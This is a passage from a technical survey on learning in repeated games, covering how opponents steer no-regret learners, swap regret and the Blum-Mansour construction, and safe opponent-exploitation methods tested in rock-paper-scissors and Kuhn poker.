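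Hartline traces the idea to a 2018 paper by Mark Braverman and colleagues, who studied a seller facing a buyer with a mean-based bidding algorithm. By changing the auction over time, the seller can extract the full value of the goods and leave the buyer with no net gain. A seller that commits to one auction earns the monopoly revenue, which is less.

Learners outside this class can be vulnerable too. Upper-confidence-bound algorithms, a standard choice for bandit problems, play the action with the highest optimistic estimate of reward. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) shows that in some games an opponent can inflate those estimates by giving the learner high rewards early, then use the inflated estimates to earn more than its Stackelberg value.

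Steering fails in constant-sum games and whenever the learner has only two actions. Finding the best way to steer a mean-based learner is a hard planning problem. Deng and colleagues treat the learner's totals as a position in space that the opponent moves with every action, and the learner's response depends on which region the position is in. They left open whether anyone can compute the best path. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) notes that this formulation does not give an efficient method in general, whereas the Stackelberg value can be computed from the two reward tables in polynomial time. Still, an opponent doesn't need the best path to profit, as the two-step plan above shows.

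### Swap regret

Swap regret asks how much the learner could have gained by replacing each of its actions, wherever it played it, with a fixed substitute. With pₜ(i) and rₜ(i) again standing for the probability and reward of action i in round t,

swap regret = max over f of Σₜ Σᵢ pₜ(i) [rₜ(f(i)) − rₜ(i)],

where f assigns a substitute to every action. External regret allows only rules that replace everything with the same action, so it is never larger than swap regret.

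In the example, the best rule replaces Right with Mid and keeps Left. It gains 4,500 points, so the learner has a large swap regret. External regret doesn't capture this gain because it is measured by replacing Left with Mid as well, and Mid's losses in the first 5,500 rounds exactly cancel its later gains.

With two actions, the only swap rules that change anything are "always the first", "always the second" and "exchange the two". The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two rules. A no-regret learner with two actions therefore has low swap regret, so no opponent can steer it.

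### The Blum-Mansour construction

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a way to turn any no-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret. The learner runs K copies of the algorithm, one for each of its K actions. Copy i is responsible for the rounds in which the learner plays action i. In each round:

1. Every copy i recommends a mixed strategy, which gives action j the probability qₜ(i, j).
2. The learner finds probabilities pₜ that satisfy pₜ(j) = Σᵢ pₜ(i) qₜ(i, j) for every action j, and draws its action from them.
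3. The learner reports the rewards to each copy i after multiplying them by pₜ(i).

The equation in step 2 always has a solution, because it describes the stationary distribution of a Markov chain. The equation implies that the learner plays each action with the same probability whether it draws the action directly from pₜ or picks a copy i with probability pₜ(i) and follows that copy's recommendation.

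The proof takes two lines. If each copy has external regret of at most R on the rewards it receives, then for any substitute f(i),

Σₜ pₜ(i) Σⱼ qₜ(i, j) rₜ(j) ≥ Σₜ pₜ(i) rₜ(f(i)) − R.

When we add this up over all copies, the left side becomes the learner's own total reward, by the equation in step 2, and the first term on the right becomes the reward after the swaps. The swap regret is therefore at most KR.

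For Hedge one can do better. Copy i sees rewards no larger than pₜ(i), so the second term of its regret bound shrinks from ηT/8 to η/8 times the sum of pₜ(i)² over the rounds. In any round these squares add up to at most 1 across the copies. The total is then at most (K ln K)/η + ηT/8, and the best choice of η gives

swap regret ≤ √(TK ln K / 2).

This is √K times the bound on Hedge's external regret. With three actions and 10,000 rounds, it is 128 points instead of 74, a moderate increase. Hartline gives a bound of the same order and notes that the construction also works when the learner sees only its own rewards.

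### Why low swap regret prevents steering

The proof groups together all the rounds in which the learner plays the same action b. If the learner randomises, each round counts towards every action in proportion to the probability of playing that action. Let β_b be the group's share of the game, y_b the opponent's average mixture within the group, and ρ_b the average amount per round that the learner would have gained there by replacing b with the best substitute. The swap regret per round is r = Σ β_b ρ_b.

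If ρ_b is zero, b is a best response to y_b. The opponent could have committed to y_b and received the same response, so its average payoff in this group is at most its Stackelberg value S.

If ρ_b is positive, the opponent may do better than S, but only to a limited extent. The most it can earn while b is within ρ of a best response is the solution of a linear program, and this solution is a concave, piecewise linear function of ρ. Hartline concludes that some constant C, which depends only on the game, keeps it below S + Cρ for every action. Adding up the groups gives

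opponent's average reward ≤ Σ β_b (S + Cρ_b) = S + Cr.

As the swap regret per round vanishes, so does any gain from steering.

In the example, S is 0 and C is 2. While the learner plays Right, an opponent that plays Bottom with probability q earns 4q − 2, and Mid would have earned the learner 2q − 1. Every point the opponent gains therefore adds half a point to the learner's swap regret, which matches the 9,000 and 4,500 above. The learner's rewards range from −1 to 1, so the Blum-Mansour bound doubles to 257 points, and the opponent can gain at most 514 points over 10,000 rounds, or about 0.05 a round.

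*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* recounts later work that established the converse, that an opponent with suitable rewards can manipulate a no-regret learner whose swap regret can grow in proportion to T. For a single learner and an ordinary reward table, low swap regret is therefore necessary and sufficient to prevent this manipulation.

### How slowly the protection can arrive

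The constant C can be very large, as Hartline illustrates with a game in which one of the learner's rewards is tiny, here 0.01. The opponent again chooses the row, and its reward is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 0, 0.01 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the opponent commits to Up with any positive probability, the learner's best response is Right, and the opponent earns nothing. The opponent's Stackelberg value is 0. But a learner that plays Left against constant Up loses only 0.01 points per round, so it may take a long time to stop. In this game, where C is 100, a learner that plays Left half the time has a swap regret of 0.005 per round, while the opponent averages 0.5.

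For two actions and rewards between 0 and 1, swap regret over T rounds is at most √(T ln 2). In games shorter than about 6,900 rounds, this bound is consistent with the opponent earning the maximum reward of 1 in every round. The bound guarantees that the opponent averages less than 0.1 per round only in games longer than about 690,000 rounds. If the learner's reward were ten times smaller, both numbers of rounds would be a hundred times larger.

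Part of the problem is that swap regret depends on the scale of the learner's rewards, while the opponent's gain does not, as *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* points out. A learner that knew its rewards never exceeded 0.01 could rescale them and learn much faster, but that doesn't help in a game where other outcomes have much larger stakes.

### Menus of outcomes

*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) describes a learning algorithm by its menu, the set of average outcomes that an opponent can bring about against it in the long run. An average outcome is how often each pair of actions occurs. In the steering example, it is 50% Top and Left, 5% Bottom and Left, and 45% Bottom and Right. These frequencies determine both players' average rewards, so an opponent that understands the algorithm picks its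 preferred outcome from the menu.

An opponent can play the same mixture in every round, so a menu must contain, for every mixture x of the opponent, an outcome in which the opponent plays x and the learner independently plays some mixture y. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that every closed convex set of outcomes that meets this requirement is the menu of some algorithm. They use David Blackwell's approachability theorem, which gives conditions under which a player can force an average of vectors towards a chosen set. A learner can also enlarge its menu by offering the opponent a schedule of moves and returning to its original algorithm if the opponent departs from the schedule.

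All algorithms with low swap regret turn out to have the same menu. It consists of the outcomes in which the opponent commits to a mixture and the learner best-responds, together with all averages of such outcomes. The opponent's reward is an average too, so it is highest at one of the committed outcomes, where it is the Stackelberg value. Every no-regret algorithm's menu contains this one, so no stricter form of regret could narrow the opponent's choices further. (These results leave out a few degenerate games, such as those in which the learner has two identical actions.)

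Arunachaleswaran and colleagues compare algorithms by what the learner earns, because the smallest menu for the opponent is not necessarily the best one for the learner. One algorithm Pareto-dominates another if, in the long run, it earns the learner at least as much whatever the opponent's rewards are, and more for some of them. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm Pareto-dominates it.

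Under every no-regret algorithm, the worst average outcome on the menu gives the learner its security value, but the algorithms differ in how many outcomes are that bad. A no-regret algorithm whose menu has finitely many corners is Pareto-optimal exactly when its worst outcomes are the same as those on the low-swap-regret menu. If its menu has an extra worst outcome, the learner can redesign the algorithm to remove it. Opponents that would have chosen that outcome must then choose another, which cannot be worse for the learner.

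The steered outcome in the example is one of these extra outcomes, because it gives the learner only 0 and has high swap regret. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues find a class of games in which a family of algorithms, including Hedge, is Pareto-dominated. Algorithms with low swap regret are always Pareto-optimal.

This is a good argument against Hedge in such games, but a weaker argument for low swap regret. Infinitely many other menus are Pareto-optimal, and in some contracting problems both sides can do better if the learner uses a manipulable algorithm. An algorithm can also be Pareto-optimal without being safe. One that always plays the learner's part of its favourite outcome is Pareto-optimal, but in Chicken that means always daring, which guarantees the learner nothing.

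A learner with a guess about its opponent's rewards can start with the low-swap-regret menu and add outcomes that would tempt such an opponent and benefit the learner. It keeps its external regret low while doing this, in case the guess is wrong.

### Hidden information and several moves

Swap regret has a clear meaning when the learner picks one action from a list, but a swap can mean more than one thing when a strategy covers many choices. In a Bayesian game, where players have private information, a strategy specifies what to do for each piece of information. In an extensive-form game such as poker, it covers every decision in the sequence.

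Suppose a buyer's value for an item is either low or high, and the buyer bids with probability 1/2 at either value. The buyer could be flipping a coin between "always bid" and "never bid", or between "bid only if the value is low" and "bid only if it is high". Both descriptions give the same behaviour, but a rule that replaces "always bid" with another strategy changes only the first description.

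*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* compares several ways to resolve this:

- *Linear swap regret* allows only swaps that act directly on the probabilities. Efficient algorithms can keep it low, but it can be zero while an opponent is still manipulating the learner.
- *Normal-form swap regret* treats every complete plan as a separate action. Keeping it low prevents manipulation, but the number of plans can grow exponentially with the size of the game. Lower bounds for extensive-form games show that learning can then take an impractical number of rounds.
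- *Profile swap regret*, which the paper introduces, uses only the average outcome. It divides this outcome into parts in which the two players act independently, then adds up what the learner could have gained by best-responding in each part. Of all possible divisions, it uses the one with the smallest total.

A learner is non-manipulable in these games exactly when its profile swap regret grows more slowly than T. This follows from the menu, because outcomes with zero profile swap regret are averages of outcomes in which the learner best-responds to a committed opponent. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that limits the opponent's total gain above its Stackelberg value to the order of √(dT), where d measures the size of the game. Computing the profile swap regret of a given record of play is NP-hard, even in Bayesian games, although a learner can efficiently keep it low.

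The equivalence assumes that the learner sees the opponent's strategy. A learner that sees only what each of its own strategies would have earned needs a stronger condition, polytope swap regret, to be safe from manipulation in every game that fits its observations.

### Several learners at once

*Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers a marketplace in which several sellers use learning algorithms and the platform's owner is the opponent. If the sellers shared a private source of randomness, they could act as one player, and the earlier results would apply. But competitors may not trust each other enough to do this, and regulators often restrict what they can share, so each seller has to randomise independently.

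Low swap regret for each learner separately is then not enough. In the paper's example, the opponent and two learners each choose 0 or 1. Each learner earns 1 if it matches the opponent, and the opponent earns 1 if the learners disagree. Both learners use the Blum-Mansour construction with Hedge. They see the same history, so they always have the same probability p of playing 1, and they disagree with probability

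2p(1 − p) = 1/2 − 2(p − 1/2)².

The opponent wants p to stay near 1/2. If it alternates between 0 and 1, neither number gets ahead by more than one round, and its average reward is at least 1/2 − 1/(8T). If it commits to flipping a fair coin, chance puts one number ahead by about √T rounds. The learning rate is 1/√T, so a lead of this size moves p by an amount that doesn't shrink as the game gets longer. A biased coin also moves p. Alternating therefore gives the opponent a lasting advantage over any commitment.

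The advantage is small. The proof guarantees only about 0.00001 a round, although a rough calculation for the fair coin gives a difference of about 0.015. The example shows that joint manipulation is possible, but not that the manipulators would gain much from it.

#### An algorithm that prevents it

Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that keep every learner's swap regret low and prevent joint manipulation. The target is the set of outcomes in which the opponent commits to a mixture and the learners respond with a Nash equilibrium among themselves, together with averages of such outcomes. After each round, the learners update a running total U of the differences between the outcomes that occurred and points in the target set. They then do the following:

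1. They set up an imaginary game in which they have their real rewards, but the opponent earns more the further it pushes play in the direction of U.
2. They compute a Nash equilibrium of this game and play their parts of it.
3. They use the equilibrium, including the imaginary opponent's part, as the target point for the round.

The imaginary opponent already pushes as hard as it can in the direction of U, so the real one cannot push harder. The squared length of U therefore grows by at most 2 per round. After T rounds, the length of U is at most √(2T), and the average outcome is within √(2/T) of the target set (0.014 after 10,000 rounds). A further modification makes every outcome in the target set available to an opponent that commits, which completes the proof of non-manipulability. ChatGPT 5.6 produced the first version of the algorithm, including its main ideas.

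The learners don't have to communicate during play, because each can repeat the same calculation from the opponent's public moves. But they have to agree on the algorithm beforehand and know each other's rewards, though not the opponent's. If one learner departs from the plan in a harmful way, the others can detect it by comparing their rewards with the rewards they expected. They then switch to a Blum-Mansour algorithm for bandit feedback, which limits their own swap regret but no longer prevents joint manipulation.

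#### The price is computing Nash equilibria

The algorithm computes a Nash equilibrium in every round, and nobody knows an efficient way to do this in general. Collina and colleagues prove that this difficulty is unavoidable. In their proof, two learners play an arbitrary two-player game, and the learners' rewards don't depend on the opponent. The opponent can stay out and earn 0, or name a learner and an alternative action. It then earns what that learner would have gained by switching to that action, or loses what the learner would have lost.

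An opponent that sees the learners' mixtures can name a profitable switch for one of them unless the mixtures are a Nash equilibrium, in which case the opponent can earn nothing. Algorithms that keep the opponent's average earnings close to 0 must therefore play close to an equilibrium in most rounds, so the mixtures from a randomly chosen round are probably an approximate equilibrium. Efficient algorithms with this guarantee for every game would give an efficient randomised method for finding approximate Nash equilibria, which most complexity theorists think is impossible.

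This is a worst-case result. Earlier papers found efficient non-manipulable algorithms for repeated single-item auctions, where the game has more structure and the seller's aim is known.

Facing several learners can also hurt the opponent. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two no-regret learners in which the opponent earns less than its Stackelberg value, defined here as what it would get if the learners responded with a Nash equilibrium. The opponent can guarantee only what it would get if they responded with a correlated equilibrium, in which their actions may depend on each other.

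### Feigned payoffs

To collect its Stackelberg value, an opponent has to know how the learner will respond, and therefore something about the learner's rewards. If it doesn't, it can try different mixtures and watch the responses. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that, in one family of games, an opponent with M actions can find its Stackelberg strategy in a number of rounds polynomial in M against any learner with low swap regret, but needs exponentially many rounds against some mean-based learners. A mean-based learner responds to the whole history, which makes it easy to steer but hard to learn about, because each new trial has to outweigh all the previous ones.

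A learner can also mislead its opponent deliberately. In *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, Handina, Li and colleagues (2026) study an opponent that starts with a prediction of the learner's rewards. Ideally, the opponent would earn close to its Stackelberg value if the prediction is accurate and have low regret if it is not. They prove that in some games no algorithm for the opponent can do both against every learner with low external regret, or even against every learner with low swap regret. The learner can behave as if it had different rewards and lead the opponent away from the actions that would produce the Stackelberg outcome. It can do this and still meet its own guarantee, because its regret has to be low only over the whole game.

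Feigning is harder if the learner must also have low regret within every sufficiently long stretch of the game. When each player has two actions, the opponent can then test a prediction by playing slightly to either side of the predicted Stackelberg strategy and checking whether the learner's response changes. Handina and colleagues find that in larger games, confirming a prediction can take as long as finding the Stackelberg strategy without one.

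### What the opponent can still collect

Low swap regret takes away the opponent's gain from changing its play over time, but doesn't reduce what the opponent can earn by committing to a fixed mixture of actions. Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, provided the learner has no weakly dominated action (one that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats). If the learner is indifferent between two responses, the opponent adjusts its mixture slightly so that the response it wants becomes strictly better for the learner.

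In the auction, a buyer that cannot be manipulated still faces the monopoly price. In Chicken, every no-regret learner is non-manipulable because each player has only two actions. Yet a column player that always dares still gets its Stackelberg value, and the learner gets only its security value. Deterring an opponent from committing to such a policy requires a different kind of guarantee.

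## Exploiting a weak opponent with past winnings

In a zero-sum game, a maximin strategy is safe but may win very little from a weak opponent. A program that best-responds to a model of its opponent can win far more, but also lose far more if the opponent foresees its play.

One compromise is to let the agent risk only what it has already won. The agent tracks how far its expected reward has exceeded the security value over past rounds, and this surplus limits how much it may lose in expectation in the next round.

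### Safe Policy Selection

McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, introduced ε-safe strategies and an algorithm that adjusts ε during play, Safe Policy Selection (SPS). The agent must know the table of rewards and see the opponent's actions. It also needs an opponent model, which can be any procedure that estimates how well a given strategy would do against this opponent. Let v be the security value and f(t) a small positive allowance for round t. The agent starts with ε₁ = f(1) and repeats four steps:

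1. Among all εₜ-safe strategies, choose the one the model rates highest, xₜ.
2. Draw an action from xₜ and observe the opponent's action bₜ.
3. Update the opponent model.
4. Set εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + f(t+1) + u(xₜ, bₜ) − v.

The term u(xₜ, bₜ) averages over the agent's own random draw, so it does not depend on whether the agent happened to win the round. The agent can calculate it exactly from its own probabilities and the opponent's actual move.

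Suppose the model predicts rock in rock-paper-scissors. If ε is at most 1/3, the ε-safe strategy with the most paper plays rock with probability 1/3, paper with probability 1/3 + ε and scissors with probability 1/3 − ε. It gains 2ε if the opponent plays rock and loses ε otherwise, so a correct prediction triples ε even before the allowance is added. If a bad run has reduced ε to 0.01 by round 100, and the allowance is f(t) = 1/t, four correct predictions in a row bring ε above 1, and the agent may then play any strategy. The constraint therefore has little effect on an agent that predicts well, but it soon forces an agent that predicts badly to play almost uniformly.

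### The bound on the total loss

Write gₜ = u(xₜ, bₜ) − v for the agent's expected gain over the security value in round t. Adding up the updates from step 4 gives

ε_{T+1} = [f(1) + … + f(T+1)] + [g₁ + … + g_T].

Because xₜ is εₜ-safe, gₜ is at least −εₜ, and so εₜ₊₁ is at least f(t+1). The balance never becomes negative. Putting ε_{T+1} ≥ f(T+1) into the equation leaves

g₁ + … + g_T ≥ −[f(1) + … + f(T)].

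So the agent's total expected reward falls short of T × v by at most the sum of the allowances. McCracken and Bowling write out the proof only for an opponent that does the greatest possible damage in every round. The argument above also covers an opponent that loses on purpose to raise ε and then exploits the agent, since it can win back at most what it gave away plus the allowances.

McCracken and Bowling use f(t) = β/t, where β is the difference between the security value and the lowest reward in the table. In rock-paper-scissors, β is 1. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000 is about 7.5, so the agent loses at most about 7.5 points in expectation over 1,000 rounds. Over 10,000 rounds the limit is 9.8 points, compared with 148 for Hedge. SPS has the tighter limit partly because it starts from a known maximin strategy.

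Jeary and Turrini object that the proof establishes safety only as the number of rounds goes to infinity. This seems too harsh, since the sum of the allowances is an explicit bound for any number of rounds. The sum can even stay finite over infinitely many rounds. With f(t) = 1/t², for example, it never exceeds 1.65 points. The more serious gap is that no theorem shows that SPS will win as much as its opponent model would have allowed.

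### The rock-paper-scissors tournament

McCracken and Bowling tested whether the constraint hinders good modellers. They took 24 opponent-modelling programs and one random player from the First International RoShamBo (rock-paper-scissors) Programming Competition. Across 50 baseline tournaments, in which every program played 1,000 games against every other, the random player came 20th out of 25. They then ran 50 more tournaments for each modeller, in which only that program used SPS. Most of the programs recommend a single action, so SPS solved a small linear program to find the ε-safe strategy most likely to play that action.

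SPS significantly raised the scores of 15 of the 24 programs, at the 99% confidence level. Four scores fell, but not significantly. The scores below are totals over a program's 24 matches.

| Program | Score alone | Score with SPS | Rank alone | Rank with SPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iocaine Powder | 4,123 | 4,116 | 1 | 1 |
| RussRocker4 | 1,583 | 2,731 | 11 | 4 |
| ZQ Bot | −260 | 1,742 | 21 | 6 |
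| Knucklehead | −5,810 | 154 | 24 | 20 |
| Peterbot | −19,674 | 101 | 25 | 15 |

SPS improved RussRocker4's results by reducing its losses to strong programs. On its own, RussRocker4 lost to Iocaine Powder by 519 points per match and to another strong program, Phasenbott, by 530. With SPS it lost by 14 and 6, and it still beat the weakest programs by as much as before. The loss of 14 exceeds the bound of 7.5, but the bound applies to expected reward. The average over 50 matches has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so bad luck can explain the difference.

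Two results were much worse than the theory would suggest. Knucklehead beat Peterbot by 803 points per match on its own but by only 279 with SPS, and ACT-R Lag2's margin against Peterbot fell from 397 to 196. McCracken and Bowling suggest that a slight change in one program's behaviour can trigger a different style of play in the other. SPS's account of past winnings doesn't record this loss because it compares the agent's reward only with the security value. An agent can therefore remain safe even if its play causes a weak opponent to lose less.

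Using Hedge to choose between random play and the modeller also helped many of the weak programs, but it significantly lowered the scores of five of the stronger ones.

### Gifts

*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015), which develops a 2012 conference paper, sets a stricter standard. Over a match of any finite length, the agent's total expected reward must be at least T × v. Ganzfried and Sandholm had conjectured in earlier work that no agent could exploit an opponent under this condition, but *Safe Opponent Exploitation* refutes the conjecture.

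Their account works like that of SPS with the allowances removed:

k₁ = 0, kₜ₊₁ = kₜ + u(xₜ, bₜ) − v,

and the agent must play a kₜ-safe strategy in round t. The proof is the same, except that the sum of the allowances is now zero. But the agent begins with nothing to risk, so it has to start with an equilibrium strategy. The balance can grow only if the opponent does worse against that strategy than it needed to.

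Ganzfried and Sandholm call an opponent's strategy a gift if it fails to be a best response to at least one of the agent's equilibrium strategies.

Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts. Its only equilibrium strategy is uniform play, which earns 0 against everything, so every opponent strategy is a best response to it. An agent cannot exploit anyone in this game without accepting some possible loss. If it departed from uniform play for the first time in some round, an opponent that knew its rule could make the most damaging reply in that round and play uniformly ever after, leaving the agent's total below zero. The agent can accept possible losses through small allowances, as in SPS, or through a fixed loss budget for every round, as in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026).

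Kuhn poker, the three-card game described earlier, does allow gifts. The second player makes one by calling a bet with a jack, because the jack cannot win. Calling too often with a queen is not a gift, because in every equilibrium strategy the first player either never bets or bets in a way that gives the second player the same average payoff for calling with a queen as for folding it.

The word "some" in the definition also matters, because how much an agent gains from a mistake can depend on which equilibrium strategy the agent plays. In Kuhn poker, the first player has a whole family of equilibrium strategies. In one of them, the first player never opens with a bet. If the second player then bets with a queen, the first player calls with a king and folds with a jack, so the bet earns −1/2 on average, whereas checking would have earned 0. In another, the first player bets all its kings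 and a third of its jacks. A first player who checks then never holds a king, so the second player loses nothing by betting with a queen. The agent therefore has a reason to choose its equilibrium strategy with the opponent in mind.

### Why the winnings must be expected winnings

It is unsafe for an agent to risk the points it has actually won. For example, an agent might play rock-paper-scissors uniformly until it is ahead and then stake its lead on a move that the opponent can predict. In the first round it wins, draws or loses with probability 1/3 each. If it wins, it bets the point in the second round and loses it. If it draws or loses, it keeps playing uniformly. Its expected total after two rounds is −1/3.

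The agent's early wins and losses are both luck. It turns a fair game into a losing one by betting its winnings when it is ahead, while its losses stand. Against an opponent that always predicts the risky move, the agent loses about 20 points in expectation over 1,000 rounds, and the loss grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Tracking expected winnings instead avoids the problem, because uniform play adds exactly zero to that total in every round, regardless of the draw.

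### Three ways to spend the account

Ganzfried and Sandholm propose several algorithms with this account:

- *Risk What You've Won in Expectation* plays, in every round, the strategy that the model rates highest among all kₜ-safe strategies.
- *Best Equilibrium and Full Exploitation When Possible* plays the equilibrium strategy that does best against the model. When the balance covers the whole worst-case loss of a best response to the model, it plays that best response instead.
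- *Best Equilibrium Followed by Full Exploitation* saves its balance until it can afford to best-respond in every remaining round. It has to know how long the match will last.

Jeary and Turrini tested close variants of all three in a version of Kuhn poker with six cards. They repeated each 1,000-hand match 40,000 times, with the agent in the first seat. One opponent chose every action at random, and a second stayed within 0.2 of equilibrium probabilities at each decision. A third, "dynamic" opponent played at random for 100 hands and then best-responded for 900. The fourth played an equilibrium strategy. The value of the game is −0.061. When the agent starts from an almost exact equilibrium strategy, it wins the following number of chips per hand, with 95% margins below 0.001.

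| Agent | Random | Near equilibrium | Dynamic | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equilibrium strategy | 0.141 | −0.038 | −0.041 | −0.061 |
| Saves for the end | 0.172 | −0.037 | −0.042 | −0.061 |
| Full exploitation when possible | 0.202 | −0.037 | −0.040 | −0.061 |
| Risks expected winnings | 0.270 | −0.036 | −0.035 | −0.061 |

The agent did best by risking a little of its past winnings in every round. This nearly doubled its winnings from the random opponent, with no measurable loss to the equilibrium opponent. Saving the winnings for the end did worst of the three methods. Against the dynamic opponent, it did slightly worse than not exploiting at all, because this opponent had stopped making mistakes by the time the agent had saved enough winnings to exploit it. Every method gained at most 0.002 chips per hand from the near-equilibrium opponent, so the approach helps mainly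 against opponents that play very badly.

The best method also takes the most computation, because the agent has to find the best strategy within a safety limit after every hand. The method that fully exploits the opponent when possible needs only ordinary best responses.

### Hidden cards

In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent's move is all the agent needs to see to update its account of past winnings, but a hand of poker shows only what the opponent did with one card after one sequence of bets. To stay safe, the agent must assume the opponent would have played a best response in every other situation. Jeary and Turrini's agents compute the most damaging opponent strategy consistent with the moves and card they saw, then update the account as if they had faced it.

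This undercounts the gifts. Suppose again that an agent bets all its kings and a third of its jacks against an opponent who always calls with a jack. The agent holds a king and the opponent a jack in one hand in six, and the opponent loses an extra chip by calling, so the true gift averages 1/6 of a chip per hand. The agent adds 1/6 to its account when it sees such a call, but this happens in only a sixth of the hands, so the account grows by an average of 1/36 per hand.

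Jeary and Turrini assume that both players show their cards after every hand. In ordinary poker, a player who folds doesn't show their card, so the agent must assume it was the one that makes the fold least costly. An opponent who folds every king to a bet also gives away 1/6 of a chip per hand against this agent, since the agent's bet would have been a bluff. The agent can't add any of this to its account, because the folded card might have been a queen, and folding a queen costs nothing.

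Hidden cards also distort the opponent model. Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, proves that estimates based on the hands that reach a showdown converge to the wrong answer. When the opponent faces a bet with a king, the agent sees the king only if the opponent calls, so it estimates that the opponent never folds kings, however often that happens. More data only make the agent more confident in this estimate. The agent can also see how often the opponent folds, but that is not enough to correct the model. An opponent who folds too many strong hands and too few weak ones can look exactly like a sensible player, although the two call for different responses.

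Guo's remedy is for the agent to steer some hands towards a showdown and use subtraction to work out which hands the opponent folded. In Kuhn poker, if the agent bluffs 1,000 times with a jack, the opponent will have held a king about 500 times. If the agent sees the opponent call with a king 300 times, the opponent must have folded a king about 200 times.

Gathering this information is risky because the agent may have to depart from equilibrium to reach the right situation often enough. An equilibrium strategy in the first seat bluffs into a king in at most one hand in 18. Bluffing with half its jacks raises this to one in 12, but costs up to 1/18 of a chip per hand in the worst case, as calculated earlier. Guo defines "safe observation capacity" as the highest frequency with which a sufficiently safe agent can bring about a given situation, leaving out the opponent's part in it. The capacity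 rises with the permitted loss, but each equal increase in that loss adds no more capacity than the one before. The number of hands the agent needs is inversely proportional to the capacity, under conditions Guo specifies, and halving the error takes four times as many hands.

In Guo's experiments with a million hands, the opponent in one test folded too often in the last betting round, and this kind of probing raised the gain that the agent could certify from 0.485 to 0.692. Probing beat public actions alone on all three kinds of mistake Guo tested. The probes draw on a fixed slack per hand instead of an account, and they are safe against any opponent. But what the agent learns from them is reliable only if the opponent doesn't change its play in the meantime.

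### Agents that know only an approximate equilibrium

An agent using the account without allowances has to start from an exact equilibrium strategy. Suppose its only strategy is exploitable for 0.04 chips per hand. A strong opponent can push the balance below zero in the first hand, leaving the agent with no strategy safe enough to continue with. Agents for large poker games usually have no exact equilibrium strategy, because they solve a simplified game, with similar cards or bet sizes grouped together, and translate the result back.

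Jeary and Turrini therefore replace v in the account with the lower floor v′, the worst-case reward of the agent's starting strategy. They call an algorithm "prime-safe" if its expected average reward per hand is never below v′. The balance can then never become negative, and the same proof works.

Because v′ is lower than v, the change also gives the agent credit whenever the opponent fails to find the most damaging reply to the agent's starting strategy, even if the opponent's play contains no gift in the original sense. A worse starting strategy therefore gives the agent more to gamble with. The effect is clear in Jeary and Turrini's results for six-card Kuhn poker. They solved games with three to six cards, translated each strategy to the six-card game, and compared playing it unchanged with risking the expected winnings above v′.

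| Cards in the solved game | v′ | Random opponent, unchanged | Random opponent, risking winnings | Dynamic opponent, unchanged | Dynamic opponent, risking winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.061 | 0.141 | 0.270 | −0.041 | −0.035 |
| 5 | −0.072 | 0.050 | 0.371 | −0.060 | −0.035 |
| 4 | −0.075 | 0.079 | 0.400 | −0.060 | −0.034 |
| 3 | −0.098 | 0.036 | 0.481 | −0.085 | −0.047 |

The agent with the worst starting strategy won the most from the random opponent, but its guarantee allows it to lose 0.037 chips per hand relative to the true value of the game. That is 37 chips over 1,000 hands, with no limit on the total, so the result doesn't show that crude strategies are better. In a second game with four bet sizes, the crudest starting strategy had a v′ of −0.297 against a game value of −0.056. The agent that started from it and risked its winnings lost 0.155 chips per hand to the dynamic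 opponent, while an agent that started from the near-exact equilibrium won 0.002.

No agent in either game fell below its own v′. This is a reasonable guarantee for an agent that would have played the approximate strategy anyway, since exploiting the opponent cannot make its worst case worse. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) adopts a similar standard, called adaptation safety. Its starting point is that limits on computation leave strategies exploitable even when they aren't designed to exploit an opponent.

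### A guarantee on the winnings

All these accounts limit the agent's losses without guaranteeing any winnings. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) proves both a limit on losses and a regret bound for one algorithm, even when the agent sees only its own rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, the agent's expected total is at most 1 point below that of a chosen safe strategy, however long the match. Its regret against the best fixed strategy in hindsight over T rounds grows only as √T, up to logarithmic factors.

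The algorithm builds on an earlier method, Phased Aggression, which achieves the same for agents that can see what every action would have earned. The algorithm mixes the safe strategy with the choices of a no-regret learner, which has a very small weight at first. If the estimated rewards show that the safe strategy is missing a large gain, the algorithm doubles the learner's weight and restarts it, which begins a new phase. In phase k, the agent can lose at most 2^(k−1) points relative to the safe strategy. Before that phase starts, it has already won at least 2^(k−1) − 1 points more than the safe strategy would have, by the algorithm's own estimates, which are correct on average. So the possible loss is never more than 1 point overall. As in SPS, the agent risks more only after it has won enough to offset the possible loss.

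In rock-paper-scissors with rewards of −1, 0 and 1, the scale doubles, so the agent can lose 2 points in expectation. That is less than what SPS risks with f(t) = 1/t, but the learner's small initial weight makes the algorithm slow to exploit a weak opponent. Against an opponent that always plays rock, adding up the bounds for the separate phases guarantees no winnings over 10,000 rounds, and roughly three quarters of what always playing paper would have won over a million rounds.

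The result also requires the safe strategy to play every action with some minimum probability δ, and the regret bound grows in proportion to 1/δ. Uniform play meets this requirement easily. In games where the equilibrium strategy never plays some actions, the agent can run the algorithm on the remaining ones, but then it can exploit only the mistakes it can punish with those actions. Müller and colleagues cite an earlier proof that some condition of this kind is unavoidable. An agent that sees only its own rewards cannot guarantee both constant regret against one fixed action and low regret against all the others, because it can learn about the others only by playing them, which risks losses.

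## Counter-strategies with a limit on the worst-case loss

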